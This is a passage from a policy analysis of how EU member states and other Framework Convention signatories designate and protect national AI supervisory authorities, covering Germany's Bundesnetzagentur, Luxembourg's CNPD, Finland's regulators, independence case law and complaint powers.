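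The law has two remedies for this. The first is a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which lends expertise to other authorities on request and works towards common answers to legal questions. The centre can also set up a committee of federal and state authorities, but it has no general power to overrule them. The second is a central desk where anyone can file a complaint. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the desk forwards the complaint and informs the sender. This would have helped the Swedish parents, provided they knew about the algorithm. States can also delegate their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would remove the split between the city and the federal agency.

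In Germany, existing product authorities take the notifying role for the products they already regulate, and the Federal Office for Information Security takes it for biometric systems until the country names a permanent authority.

The federal and state data protection authorities opposed the choice, calling their exclusion a "massive weakening of fundamental rights", in Pinto's translation. Companies were more concerned about the number of authorities. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, criticised the "fragmented" responsibilities in the states. Bitkom, the larger digital industry association, welcomed the law in its statement *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), because businesses would finally know who was responsible for what.

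The states wanted supervision to be more centralised in one respect. In the position it adopted in March, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Bundesrat, the states' chamber, asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in already regulated products too. Many of the existing product authorities belong to the states, so the states were proposing to hand over some of their own work. The committee recommendations in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen* (2026) included an alternative that would have given the Bundesnetzagentur this task for only the first twelve months. The final law includes neither proposal. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat nevertheless approved the law in July and that an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed.

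The twelve-month proposal deserves more attention than it received. A regulator with some AI staff could have handled the first cases while dozens of product authorities trained their own inspectors. But companies would have had to change supervisors after a year.

### Luxembourg's data protection authority

In December 2024, Luxembourg's government introduced a bill that would make the CNPD, the national data protection commission, the default market surveillance authority, the coordinator of the other authorities and the contact point. Pinto found no other country among the 14 in her analysis that gave its data protection authority the contact role as well.

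The parliamentary file, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 8476* (2026), gives the government's reasons for choosing the CNPD. Many of the systems that the AI Act covers use personal data, so the CNPD would supervise them under data protection law in any case. Part of the Act is based on the EU's power to legislate on data protection. The Act favours data protection authorities for many high-risk uses, and the European Data Protection Supervisor already has the same role for the EU's own institutions. The government also cited the Board's recommendation.

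Seven other authorities would work alongside the CNPD. The judicial supervisory authority would cover the courts, and separate bodies would cover finance and insurance. The standards institute, ILNAS, would cover most regulated products and critical infrastructure. A planned medicines agency would handle medical devices, the utilities regulator would check how providers of essential services use high-risk systems, and the audiovisual regulator would check the labelling of deepfakes. The government argued that this arrangement assigns supervision to the authorities with the relevant expertise and avoids conflicts over jurisdiction.

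The Council of State, which reviews Luxembourg's bills, disagreed with the second part of that argument. In its opinion of 10 July 2026, it accepted a division by sector in principle but made a formal objection because the bill had no rule for overlapping complaints (Conseil d'État, 2026). For example, if a company sold one customer-scoring model to a bank and an insurer, two customers could complain about it, one to each financial authority. The bill named the CNPD as coordinator but did not specify which authority would lead, how the investigations would fit together, or how to prevent contradictory decisions.

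The bill also named both ILNAS and the government's data commissioner as notifying authorities without dividing the work between them, which led to another formal objection. The plan relied mostly on existing bodies, but the medicines agency could not take up its role because parliament had not yet passed the law creating it. The Council announced that it would not waive the second parliamentary vote on the AI bill until that law was in force.

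Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority may also have to serve as the notified body when the police or immigration authorities want to use certain biometric systems. The CNPD would then certify such a system and later supervise its use. It would need different staff for the two tasks, because officials who approved a system may be reluctant to find fault with it.

The choice of a data protection authority does not seem to have turned businesses against the bill. Luxembourg's two business chambers, the Chambre de Commerce and the Chambre des Métiers, were prepared to approve it if the government took account of their comments (*Avis commun*, 2025). They wanted competent authorities and attractive sandboxes, which they hoped would make the country a European hub for AI.

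### Finland's existing regulators

Finland divided AI supervision among existing regulators. Its Act on the Supervision of Certain Artificial Intelligence Systems entered into force on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the market surveillance authorities include the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the transport and communications agency, Traficom, which is also the contact point. In the plans that Pinto examined, the data protection authority also has a role. Traficom, the Medicines Agency and two ministries act as notifying authorities.

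This was the fastest of the four national laws, although it came five months late. The government had sent its bill to parliament before the August 2025 deadline. Each agency already had inspectors, offices and relationships with the companies in its field. An energy company that uses AI to manage a power grid can expect questions from officials who know how a grid works.

The weakness lies in the contact point's role. Pinto notes that the AI Act mentions contact points only four times and does not define their tasks. Traficom gives foreign authorities and the public the contact they need, but being a contact point does not by itself allow an agency to assign a disputed case or make a reluctant regulator open one. A state that copies Finland should write those powers into its national law and name one authority for the systems that do not fit any sector.

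The Finnish model also requires every regulator to keep up with AI. An agency that handles two AI cases a year will find it hard to retain a specialist, so the agencies would need to share experts. Germany's competence centre is one way to do this, and it would work just as well in a country without a dominant regulator.

### The EU after the deadline

The Future of Life Institute's count of June 2026 breaks down by country as follows.

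| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's law moves it into the first group, so the three groups now have ten, eleven and six countries if nothing else has changed. Poland may have joined the first group too. The lower house of its parliament adopted a bill on 11 June, but the upper house still had to vote. Luxembourg's bill was still pending in July and Spain's in August.

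None of the nine countries in the first group waited for a new agency. Italy used its cybersecurity agency, Cyprus and Lithuania used their communications regulators, and Denmark used its agency for digital government together with the data protection authority and the court administration. Hungary named a minister. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies and planned a new AI office to coordinate them later. Pinto found only two countries creating a body specifically for AI, Spain and Poland, and both were in the middle group. This supports the view that using existing bodies is quicker, but Sweden and the Czech Republic also chose existing bodies and were late.

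Pinto gives three explanations for the delays. Some governments could not decide which ministry or regulator would get which powers, which reportedly held up France for months. In other countries, such as Luxembourg, parliament was still considering the government's bill. Political events also caused delays, as when Germany held early elections in 2025 and ministries put off decisions that a new government might reverse. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 governments had not sent a bill to parliament.

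Countries found it much easier to meet their duty to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which supports the first explanation. Some also missed this deadline, 2 November 2024, but all 27 had complied by June 2026. Most of these bodies already existed and had their own mandates, so no regulator had to give up any of its jurisdiction. Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed 20, but Belgium had still not named a market surveillance authority.

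Designating an authority late causes practical problems. An authority cannot easily recruit or reorganise for a task it may not receive. The AI Act's original bans already apply, but in a country without a market surveillance authority, a person who believes a company is violating one of them has nowhere to complain under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission may start infringement proceedings against a state that has not designated an authority, and these can end in the EU's Court of Justice. The high-risk duties have been postponed, which gives the late countries more time but may also have made them less hurried.

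Counts of how many countries chose each model are less reliable than counts of designations. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries on 1 September 2026 and classified 67 percent of the countries as federated, meaning that several authorities share enforcement, and 26.7 percent as centralised. The eight centralised countries include Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the Netherlands, but all four divide supervision among many authorities in their laws or bills. The group does not include Cyprus, where one commissioner holds every role. A country with a strong coordinator can look centralised even though a company there may still deal with three authorities.

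Nine of the 14 national plans that Pinto analysed in July 2025 gave data protection authorities some market surveillance work, while those of the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave them none. France, which announced its plan later, named 17 authorities and assigned its data protection authority 15 areas of use. Pinto suspects that some governments do not trust these authorities with AI. The German draft supports her suspicion, but a government might also leave them out because they are already overworked. Data protection authorities keep their powers over personal data even where they have no role in market surveillance.

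### Signatories outside the AI Act

Several countries that have signed the Framework Convention are not bound by the AI Act. They are freer to choose an authority but lack a ready-made list of duties for it to enforce.

Norway is the closest to the EU. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which has not yet incorporated the AI Act, and in June 2026 Norway was preparing a national law to apply the Act. The government has chosen Nkom, the communications authority, as coordinating supervisor and contact point. It placed advice and promotion in a separate unit, AI Norway, within the digitalisation agency, so Nkom does not have to attract AI companies as well as inspect them. To meet Article 26, Nkom or a partner would need a remit that extends beyond the AI Act's high-risk systems. The remit would also have to cover companies as well as public bodies, because of Norway's declaration on private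 actors. Nkom or its partner would also need staff who understand discrimination and welfare law.

The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and asked its ministries for a draft law by the end of 2026. It prefers to amend the rules sector by sector, with general legislation only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. This makes several supervisors more likely than a single AI agency. The federal data protection commissioner would be a natural candidate for part of the task, but supervises companies and federal bodies, while the cantons have their own data protection authorities. Cantons and municipalities are largely responsible for social assistance. Unless the law names an oversight mechanism for them, the offices most likely to use a system like the Swedish one could do so without effective oversight.

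In a 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, within their own fields. The principles had no statutory force. The data protection regulator can investigate and impose fines, and the equality commission can act against unlawful discrimination, so the country already has much of what Article 26 requires. But a regulator can use its powers only where its own statute allows. To meet the rest of the requirements, the government would have to show that each public-sector use of AI has a supervisor with enough power to demand documents and enough staff to understand them. It would also have to name a default authority for uses without such a supervisor.

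Three major proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI models. None is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a regulator would cover only a small part of what the treaty requires, because it would examine the companies that develop the largest models, while the treaty's strictest rules concern public authorities. It would not cover, for example, a county that scores benefit applicants with a simple statistical model. The Commerce Department also exists largely to promote American business, so a law would have to protect the regulator from the department's instructions. To meet Article 26, the United States would need other bodies with civil rights expertise to oversee government uses of AI. The treaty's reservation for federal states could reduce the country's obligations for the individual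 states, but not for federal agencies.

### A decision procedure

A government can work through the choice in this order:

1. List the uses of AI that the law or the treaty covers, starting with public agencies. Beside each use, write which body already supervises the organisation concerned, and whether that body can demand documents and order the organisation to stop.
2. Choose the default authority for every use without a suitable supervisor. Start with the data protection authority and the strongest technical regulator, and compare their independence, inspection experience and staff. If the technical regulator is the better candidate, give it a human rights unit. If the data protection authority is, give it engineers and a remit that does not depend on personal data.
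3. Found a new agency only if no existing body could do the job with reasonable additions. Name an interim authority in the same law, so that someone can act while the agency recruits.
4. Leave a use with a sector regulator where knowledge of the sector is likely to decide the case. If that regulator cannot yet examine an AI system, let the default authority assist it or take over for a fixed period.
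5. Write down who leads when two authorities are responsible, who settles their disputes, and where a member of the public sends a complaint.
6. Test the draft on one difficult system before it goes to parliament. A fraud-scoring model that a city buys from a private company is a good choice, because it involves welfare, personal data, discrimination and a contractor. If the officials who drafted the law cannot agree within an hour on who would investigate it, they should go back to the list of uses.

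## Protecting the authority from government and industry pressure

An AI authority needs independence more than most product safety inspectorates do, because the state is one of the main users of the systems the authority checks. The Swedish government had a stake in its welfare agency's fraud checks, whereas a trade ministry seldom has a stake in the recall of an electric kettle. The Framework Convention applies its strictest rules to public authorities, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists some states' misuse of AI "for repressive purposes" among the dangers its drafters had in mind.

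The EU's Court of Justice described this conflict of interest in a data protection case, *Commission v Germany* (2010). It noted that a government may take part in data processing, for example through a contract with a private company. The government may also want access to a company's databases for tax collection or law enforcement, and it may favour firms that matter to the regional economy. Similarly, a city that buys an AI scoring model, a police force that wants to search a company's collection of faces, and a ministry that hopes to build a national AI industry would all have reasons to prefer a lenient supervisor.

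### Three legal standards

The Council of Europe treaty sets the weakest standard. Paragraph 142 of its explanatory report calls for oversight bodies to be "functionally independent from the relevant actors within the executive and legislative branches", meaning distant enough from them to work effectively. It accepts several types of functional independence, including an oversight function within a government body that assesses or supervises the development and use of AI. A unit in a digital ministry could therefore qualify if its head decided cases without consulting the minister. An audit team in a welfare agency would be less likely to qualify if it reported to the director who had ordered the fraud model it was auditing.

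ENNHRI and Equinet, the networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, had asked the drafters to set out specific safeguards in this report, modelled on existing Council of Europe standards, but the drafters did not. Paragraph 142 does not mention appointments, terms of office or dismissal, so a minister who can replace the head of the unit at any time might still claim to comply with it.

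Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Botta (2026) interprets this as covering pressure from the state as well as from companies. Botta also describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the article requires the same "complete independence" that data protection authorities must have.

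The main argument for a lower standard is that Article 74(8) refers to the data protection rules for a few sensitive uses of AI, which would be odd if every authority already had to meet them. Botta replies that the lawmakers may simply have wanted people with data protection expertise to handle those uses. He adds that EU law does not distinguish consistently between "independence" and "complete independence". The EU treaties call the European Central Bank "independent" and require "complete independence" of the Court of Auditors, but lawyers interpret the two requirements almost identically.

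Governments seem to prefer the less demanding reading of the independence requirement. Article 70 also covers notifying authorities, and the Future of Life Institute's overview of June 2026 lists ministers or ministries in that role in Finland, Ireland and Slovenia. However, government practice does not determine what the law requires, and the Court has tended to read independence requirements strictly.

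"Complete independence" is the strongest of the three standards. An EU directive of 1995 required it for data protection authorities, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a parallel directive for the police now do the same. The 1995 directive did not define the term, so the Court interpreted it in three cases against Germany, Austria and Hungary.

### Three judgments on data protection authorities

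Germany had two systems for supervising data protection. Commissioners who answered only to their parliaments supervised public bodies. Separate authorities supervised private companies, and every German state placed those authorities under the scrutiny of its own government, which could influence, or even cancel and replace, their decisions. The European Commission took Germany to court over this scrutiny in 2007.

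Germany argued that the authorities needed functional independence, meaning independence from the companies they supervised. It saw state scrutiny as only the administration checking itself. The Court of Justice accepted that the state governments might only want to make sure the authorities obeyed the law, but held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive. Officials who know how the ministry usually decides may adapt their own decisions in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance". The authorities also protect a fundamental right, so they have to remain above any suspicion of partiality.

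Prior compliance is hard to prove because it leaves no record. An official who expects the minister to object to an order against the welfare agency may never draft the order, and a later inquiry would find no instruction in the file. The Court therefore looked at the structure of the authorities and did not ask for evidence that a government had interfered.

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, had joined the case on the Commission's side. EDPS (2010) concluded that an authority "must also not be part of government", since the government may be an interested party. Paragraph 142 of the treaty's explanatory report, written 14 years later, allows an authority to be part of government.

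In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice found faults in the independence of Austria's Data Protection Commission, even though the law declared its members free from instructions of any kind. The six members served part-time for five-year terms, and the one who ran the daily business had always been an official of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office. The judges noted that this official still had a superior in the civil service, who supervised the official's work and could encourage or withhold a promotion. The Data Protection Commission's whole office also consisted of Chancellery staff. According to FRA's *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the judges also faulted the Chancellor's unconditional right to information about all aspects of the Data Protection Commission's work.

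Austria defended this arrangement by arguing that the directive required only functional independence. The Court of Justice replied that freedom from instructions is essential but does not by itself protect an authority from all outside influence. A state could probably have defended the Austrian arrangement under paragraph 142.

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. The law listed the grounds on which he could lose the post early, some of which required a two-thirds vote in parliament. Hungary then adopted a new constitution that replaced the supervisor with a new authority. A transitional provision ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early, and the prime minister's candidate became head of the new authority for nine years.

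Hungary argued that a state may choose its own institutions and that Jóri had no personal right to the job. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed that a state may change its model, but held that it must let the incumbent finish the term, either directly or through transitional arrangements. Otherwise a government could remove any supervisor through a reorganisation, and that threat could lead supervisors to comply with its wishes in advance. The old and new bodies also had essentially the same tasks. Hungary had made the change in its constitution, but a state cannot use its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

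The judgment came on 8 April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's term was due to end, and the Court left it to Hungary to decide how to comply. An authority head who is unlawfully removed therefore needs a national court that can quickly suspend the removal.

### The safeguards that follow

The judgments and the present data protection rules give a government a fairly complete list of safeguards to write into its AI law:

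- **Appointment.** Parliament or the government may choose the head, through a transparent procedure and with qualifications that the law sets in advance.
- **Fixed term.** The GDPR requires at least four years. No reorganisation should cut the term short.
- **Dismissal only for cause.** The law should list the grounds, such as serious misconduct, and a court should be able to review the decision.
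- **No instructions.** The ban should cover requests and informal guidance in individual cases as well as formal orders.
- **Own staff.** The authority should choose its employees, and nobody in a supervised ministry should decide on their promotion.
- **Own budget.** The Court did not require a separate budget in the Austrian case, but the GDPR now does. How large it should be and who should pay for it are separate matters.
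- **Limited access for ministers.** They can receive general reports, but a right to see every open file would let them follow investigations into their own departments.

The hope of a second term might also tempt a supervisor to please politicians. Hungary raised this point before the Court of Justice to show that the Commission's argument went too far, and the Court did not rule on it, but the concern seems justified. A single long term removes the temptation, though it also lets a government choose an ally who stays in office through two elections. A country that chooses long terms should therefore probably require broad support in parliament for the appointment.

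### The special rule for policing, migration and justice

Article 74(8) leaves supervision of certain high-risk systems to data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions. It covers systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used for these purposes. The conditions come from the data protection directive for the police and include complete independence, protected terms of office, a separate public budget and members with relevant expertise.

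The stricter conditions do not cover welfare. A model that decides who receives benefits can do serious harm, but its supervisor only has to meet the requirements of Article 70, even when the same families also appear in a police system. A government can close this gap by applying the stricter conditions to the supervisors of every AI system that public bodies use.

Germany chose an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to meet Article 74(8), while some other countries rely on their data protection authority. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* describes the chamber as Germany's answer to this special rule. Sombetzki (2025), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, had called for independent and competent supervision of the state's own high-risk systems in sensitive areas.

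Under the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the chamber consists of the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The law declares the chamber completely independent and forbids it to seek or accept instructions. Agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The chamber must report to parliament by 31 March each year, starting with a report on 2026.

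Botta reviewed the bill in March 2026 and considered this arrangement a breach of EU law. He doubted that the chamber was an authority, since the agency's leaders run it with the agency's staff and equipment. The wording of Article 74(8) may also refer only to bodies that a state had already set up under the data protection rules, which would exclude a new one, though he was less certain of this because other language versions are more open. The bill also did not require the chamber's members to know data protection law or give it a budget of its own, which would be problems even if a new body were allowed.

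These objections still apply. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee report on the bill, proposed many amendments but none to the section on the chamber. The enacted section neither provides a separate budget nor requires data protection expertise.

The Austrian judgment suggests another problem. The chamber's members are completely independent when they decide about a border control system, but they act as part of an ordinary federal agency when they decide about a system for managing workers. Any influence a ministry has over their careers remains when they sit in the chamber. The Court found a similar dual role unacceptable in Austria, although a president with a fixed term has more protection than a Chancellery official who hopes for promotion.

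The chamber covers mainly federal bodies, such as the Federal Police and the asylum office, because each German state arranges the supervision of its own public bodies, including most of the police. Each state has to find its own supervisor that satisfies Article 74(8). The chamber also does not check whether the legal requirements for using certain biometric identification systems are met in an individual case. For example, it can examine whether a face recognition system meets the Act's requirements, but not whether the police had good grounds to search for a particular person.

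The clearest weakness in the German law concerns taxes. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal revenue authority is breaking the AI Act when it administers taxes or other charges, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt. The Bundesnetzagentur may set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over the case.

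If a federal tax office used a model that wrongly marked many migrants as likely fraudsters, the finance ministry could withhold its agreement and take over the case, even though it oversees the tax office and benefits from its revenue. The Bundesnetzagentur would then hardly be independent, even by the treaty's weak standard. Data protection authorities could still investigate, but only within their own remit.

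### Four bodies compared

The table shows how the safeguards apply to three bodies with a role under the AI Act and to Hungary's data protection authority. The Hungarian entries are based on the law as it stood in 2012 and on the GDPR.

| | Hungary's minister | Spain's AI agency, AESIA | Germany's Bundesnetzagentur | Hungary's data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | The prime minister proposes, the president appoints | A council chaired by a secretary of state chooses the director | The federal government, on an advisory board's proposal | The prime minister proposes, the president appoints |
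| Term and removal | No protected term | The same council can remove the director | Normally five years, with removal for serious cause | Nine years, with removal only on listed grounds |
| Instructions | The minister belongs to the government | Autonomous management under the digital ministry | An express ban for the chamber, none for other AI work | Banned by law |
| Staff and budget | The ministry's | Its own assets, within the ministry's area | The agency's, with no separate budget for the chamber | Its own staff and a separate public budget |
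| Promotes business or AI | Yes | Partly, through support for developers | Partly, through advice and a sandbox | No |

Hungary's choice is the hardest to defend. According to the Future of Life Institute, a 2025 decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. A minister is one of the "actors within the executive" from whom a supervisor should keep its distance under the treaty, and this minister's main task is to help businesses grow. Hungary could improve this by giving the work to an office within the ministry, led by someone who has a protected term and takes no instructions. The overview lists no other market surveillance authority for policing, migration and justice. If the minister covers those fields too, the arrangement also conflicts with Article 74(8).

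AESIA has more distance from its ministry, but a secretary of state responsible for digital policy chairs the council that chooses and removes its director. That may cause little trouble when AESIA investigates a private recruitment firm, but it is a greater problem if the investigation concerns software the ministry has bought or a Spanish company it has publicly supported.

The Bundesnetzagentur probably satisfies the treaty in most of its work, with the tax cases as the obvious exception. Whether it satisfies Article 70 depends on which reading of that article is correct. Botta sees a serious risk that the Court would find the German structure unlawful, because the agency's general AI work has no rule like the chamber's ban on instructions.

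Hungary's data protection authority has the strongest formal legal protection of the four. Hungary created this authority when it removed Jóri, who also had strong legal protection. In April 2012, after the Commission objected, Hungary improved the authority's rules by narrowing the grounds for removing its head.

### Pressure from industry

Companies can influence an authority even when ministers leave it alone. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. It can happen because officials hope for a job in the industry, depend on companies for information, or come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable, and it rarely involves bribery.

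A *cooling-off period* bars officials from working for a supervised company for some time after they leave. The GDPR requires each country to prohibit members of its data protection authority from taking incompatible jobs and benefits during and after their term, but it does not say how long the prohibition should last. The AI Act only requires members of national authorities to refrain from actions incompatible with their duties, so each country must set the details. A ban of a year or two on working for companies that the official investigated seems reasonable. A ban on working anywhere in the AI industry would deter many engineers from joining the authority, unless the state paid them during the ban.

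Authorities also need rules for people who join them from industry. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former public policy manager of Facebook and WhatsApp as one of its data protection commissioners. Ireland's authority leads the EU's supervision of Meta, which owns both services. Privacy groups objected to the appointment. Industry experience can help a regulator understand how a company works, so a complete ban on such appointments would be excessive. But new officials should sell any shares they hold and stay out of cases about a former employer for at least several years.

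Because AI expertise is scarce, an authority may be tempted to borrow specialists from companies on secondment. This creates much the same problem as the Austrian managing member, since the company will later decide the specialist's promotion and pay. The authority can borrow people from universities or other regulators instead. The amended AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors, as well as staff from national authorities if those authorities agree (Osborne Clarke, 2026). A national law could allow the same and require each expert to declare any payments from AI companies.

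Dependence on company data is harder to avoid, because the developer usually knows the system best. When the US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it relied partly on Boeing employees to carry out checks on its behalf, and it did not fully understand a flight control system that later contributed to two fatal crashes. A public agency can also know more about its system than the supervisor does, as Försäkringskassan did compared with IMY in Sweden. An authority can reduce this dependence by running its own tests and by listening to users, former employees and people affected by the system.

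Many AI authorities also have a *double mandate* to promote AI and police it. Japan's experience with nuclear power is a warning. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear energy. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

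An AI authority that runs a help desk for small companies is a much milder case, but Pappelbaum argues that the more an authority fosters innovation, the more independent it must be. In the resolution accompanying the German law, the Bundestag committee wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to develop indicators of how efficient, effective and practical its advice is, but made no similar request for investigations. An agency that has to show every year that it is useful to companies, but not that it is useful to people harmed by AI systems, will probably put its best staff on the help desk.

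Norway has the cleanest solution, a separate unit for advice and promotion. Where one authority handles both advice and enforcement, different people should advise a company and investigate it, and the head of enforcement should be able to open a case without the consent of those who advised the company.

### Does legal independence lead to independent behaviour?

AI authorities are too new for anyone to have studied this question, but political scientists and economists have examined it for other agencies. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries and counted how often each bank's governor changed. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but frequent changes of governor went with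 higher inflation. A plausible explanation is that some of these governments did not follow their own laws, so the turnover of governors was a better measure of the banks' actual independence.

Studies give mixed results on whether legal independence makes regulators independent in practice. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) examined which combinations of conditions accompanied independence in practice at Western European agencies, and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient. The agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) used the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political influence, and found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice.

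The two results can be reconciled. A law can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it, and a comparison of a few agencies will include some that are more independent than their legal status suggests and some that are less. The two studies also measured actual independence differently, and neither measure is perfect. For example, a head who always does what the minister wants may stay in office for years, so long tenure doesn't prove independence.

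Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get senior posts at regulators with more legal independence. The study, *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, covered more than 700 appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. Governments apparently make up for the loss of control by choosing people they trust. A party tie does not prove that someone will decide cases unfairly, but the finding suggests that a ban on instructions is not enough if the minister can choose the head alone.

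This research is a reason to treat an AI authority's appointment procedure as seriously as its rules on dismissal. It also suggests that a new agency may be most vulnerable in its first years, before it has a reputation or allies among foreign regulators. Spain's AESIA is in this position, while the Bundesnetzagentur has decades of experience in disputes with large companies.

### The case for political control

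Voters elect governments to make policy, so an official whom no minister can instruct may seem to escape democratic control. Germany made this argument to the Court of Justice, saying that data protection authorities can interfere with the rights of citizens and companies, so a minister who answers to parliament had to be able to check whether they acted lawfully. Germany also said its system had worked for almost 30 years.

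Botta takes the argument seriously even though he criticises the German law. Germany has many market surveillance authorities, down to regional trade inspectorates. If all of them became completely independent, parliament would lose much of its influence over how the administration carries out the law. He recommended that Germany seek clarification of Article 70 during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

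The Court of Justice held that an authority can be independent of the government and still be democratically accountable. Parliament writes the law that gives the authority its powers. Parliament or the government can appoint the authority's leaders, and the law can require the authority to report on its work. The courts decide whether it has acted lawfully.

Protecting the authority from government pressure works best when the law separates policy from individual cases. Ministers should answer in parliament for whether a welfare agency uses AI to look for fraud at all, because that is a political question. But a minister who wants the savings should have no say in deciding whether a particular model discriminates against migrant mothers, which is a question of law and evidence. Some questions fall in between, such as which sectors the authority should inspect first. A government could be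 allowed to publish general priorities for these, as long as it could not use them to stop a case.

German competition law lets the government keep a final say without secret pressure. If the competition authority prohibits a merger, the economics minister may still allow it for reasons of public interest, but must do so openly and publish the reasons. Voters can judge the decision, and competitors can challenge it in court. This procedure would go too far for an AI system that violates human rights, because a minister has no right to authorise the violation. It might be acceptable for less serious breaches, such as a missing document for a system that a hospital urgently needs.

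Parliamentary scrutiny is not much use unless it is regular. Besides the chamber's annual report, the Bundestag committee plans to discuss the law every six months with representatives of the administration, business, civil society and research. It also added a requirement that the government evaluate the new structure within 18 months and again within three years. The criteria for the second evaluation include the authorities' resources and companies' views on how innovation-friendly the system is. Independence is not among the criteria, and the authorities supervise the AI systems of the government that will carry out the evaluation. Parliament could ask its audit office for a second opinion.

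Publishing the reasons for decisions helps both parliament and the courts. The amended AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the names of the parties and any penalties. The Office must also tell a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase a fine. National authorities could adopt the same practice for orders against public agencies, with exceptions for personal data and genuine security secrets.

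Judicial review protects companies and agencies better than it protects the people their systems affect. A company that receives an order has an obvious reason to sue, but a parent who never learned that a system gave them a fraud score cannot challenge it. An authority can also yield to pressure by doing nothing, which most safeguards against interference do not address. National law should therefore require an authority to give reasons when it closes a case, and should let complainants challenge that decision in court.

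## Which legal powers the authority needs

The Framework Convention requires oversight bodies to have the powers they need but does not list them. EU law lists them in two regulations that a national authority has to read together. The 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2024), sets out what inspectors may do when they check toys, machines and other products. Article 74 of the AI Act extends those powers to AI systems and to everyone with duties under the Act, including a public agency that only uses a system. The Act also adds some powers specific to AI, such as access to training data.

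Every member state must give its authority at least the powers in Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The state may let the authority use these powers directly, make it go through another public body, or require it to ask a court first. The powers have applied to AI systems since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so until then authorities can use the powers mainly against banned practices and breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules.

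A hypothetical case shows how the powers depend on each other. Suppose that in 2028 a benefits agency in an EU country buys a model from a software company and uses it to give every claimant a fraud score. A mother who stayed home with a sick child gets a high score, and the agency stops her payments while it investigates. A charity that advises parents notices that many of its migrant clients are in the same position and complains to the market surveillance authority.

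### Complaints and incident reports

Article 85 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, even if they are not a victim. Under such a rule, a charity, a trade union or a journalist could have complained on behalf of the Swedish parents.

The authority must take complaints into account in its work and have a procedure for following them up, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives nobody a right to a decision. Data protection law is stricter, since a data protection authority must handle every complaint and investigate it as far as appropriate, and complainants can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about a German savings bank, that a data protection authority may take no further action on a breach if the organisation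 has already dealt with the problem.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether an AI authority should have to decide every complaint or be free to choose its cases by risk, as product inspectors do. An authority that had to decide every complaint could spend its year on minor chatbot errors and delay investigating a welfare model that affects thousands of families. But an authority that can choose its cases can also avoid awkward ones, such as many complaints about the government. Accepting complaints without answering them would also be unlikely to satisfy the Framework Convention's article on remedies.

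A reasonable compromise is to let the authority choose which complaints to investigate in full, but require it to tell every complainant within about three months what it will do. The charity would then know by summer whether to wait, go to court or try the data protection authority.

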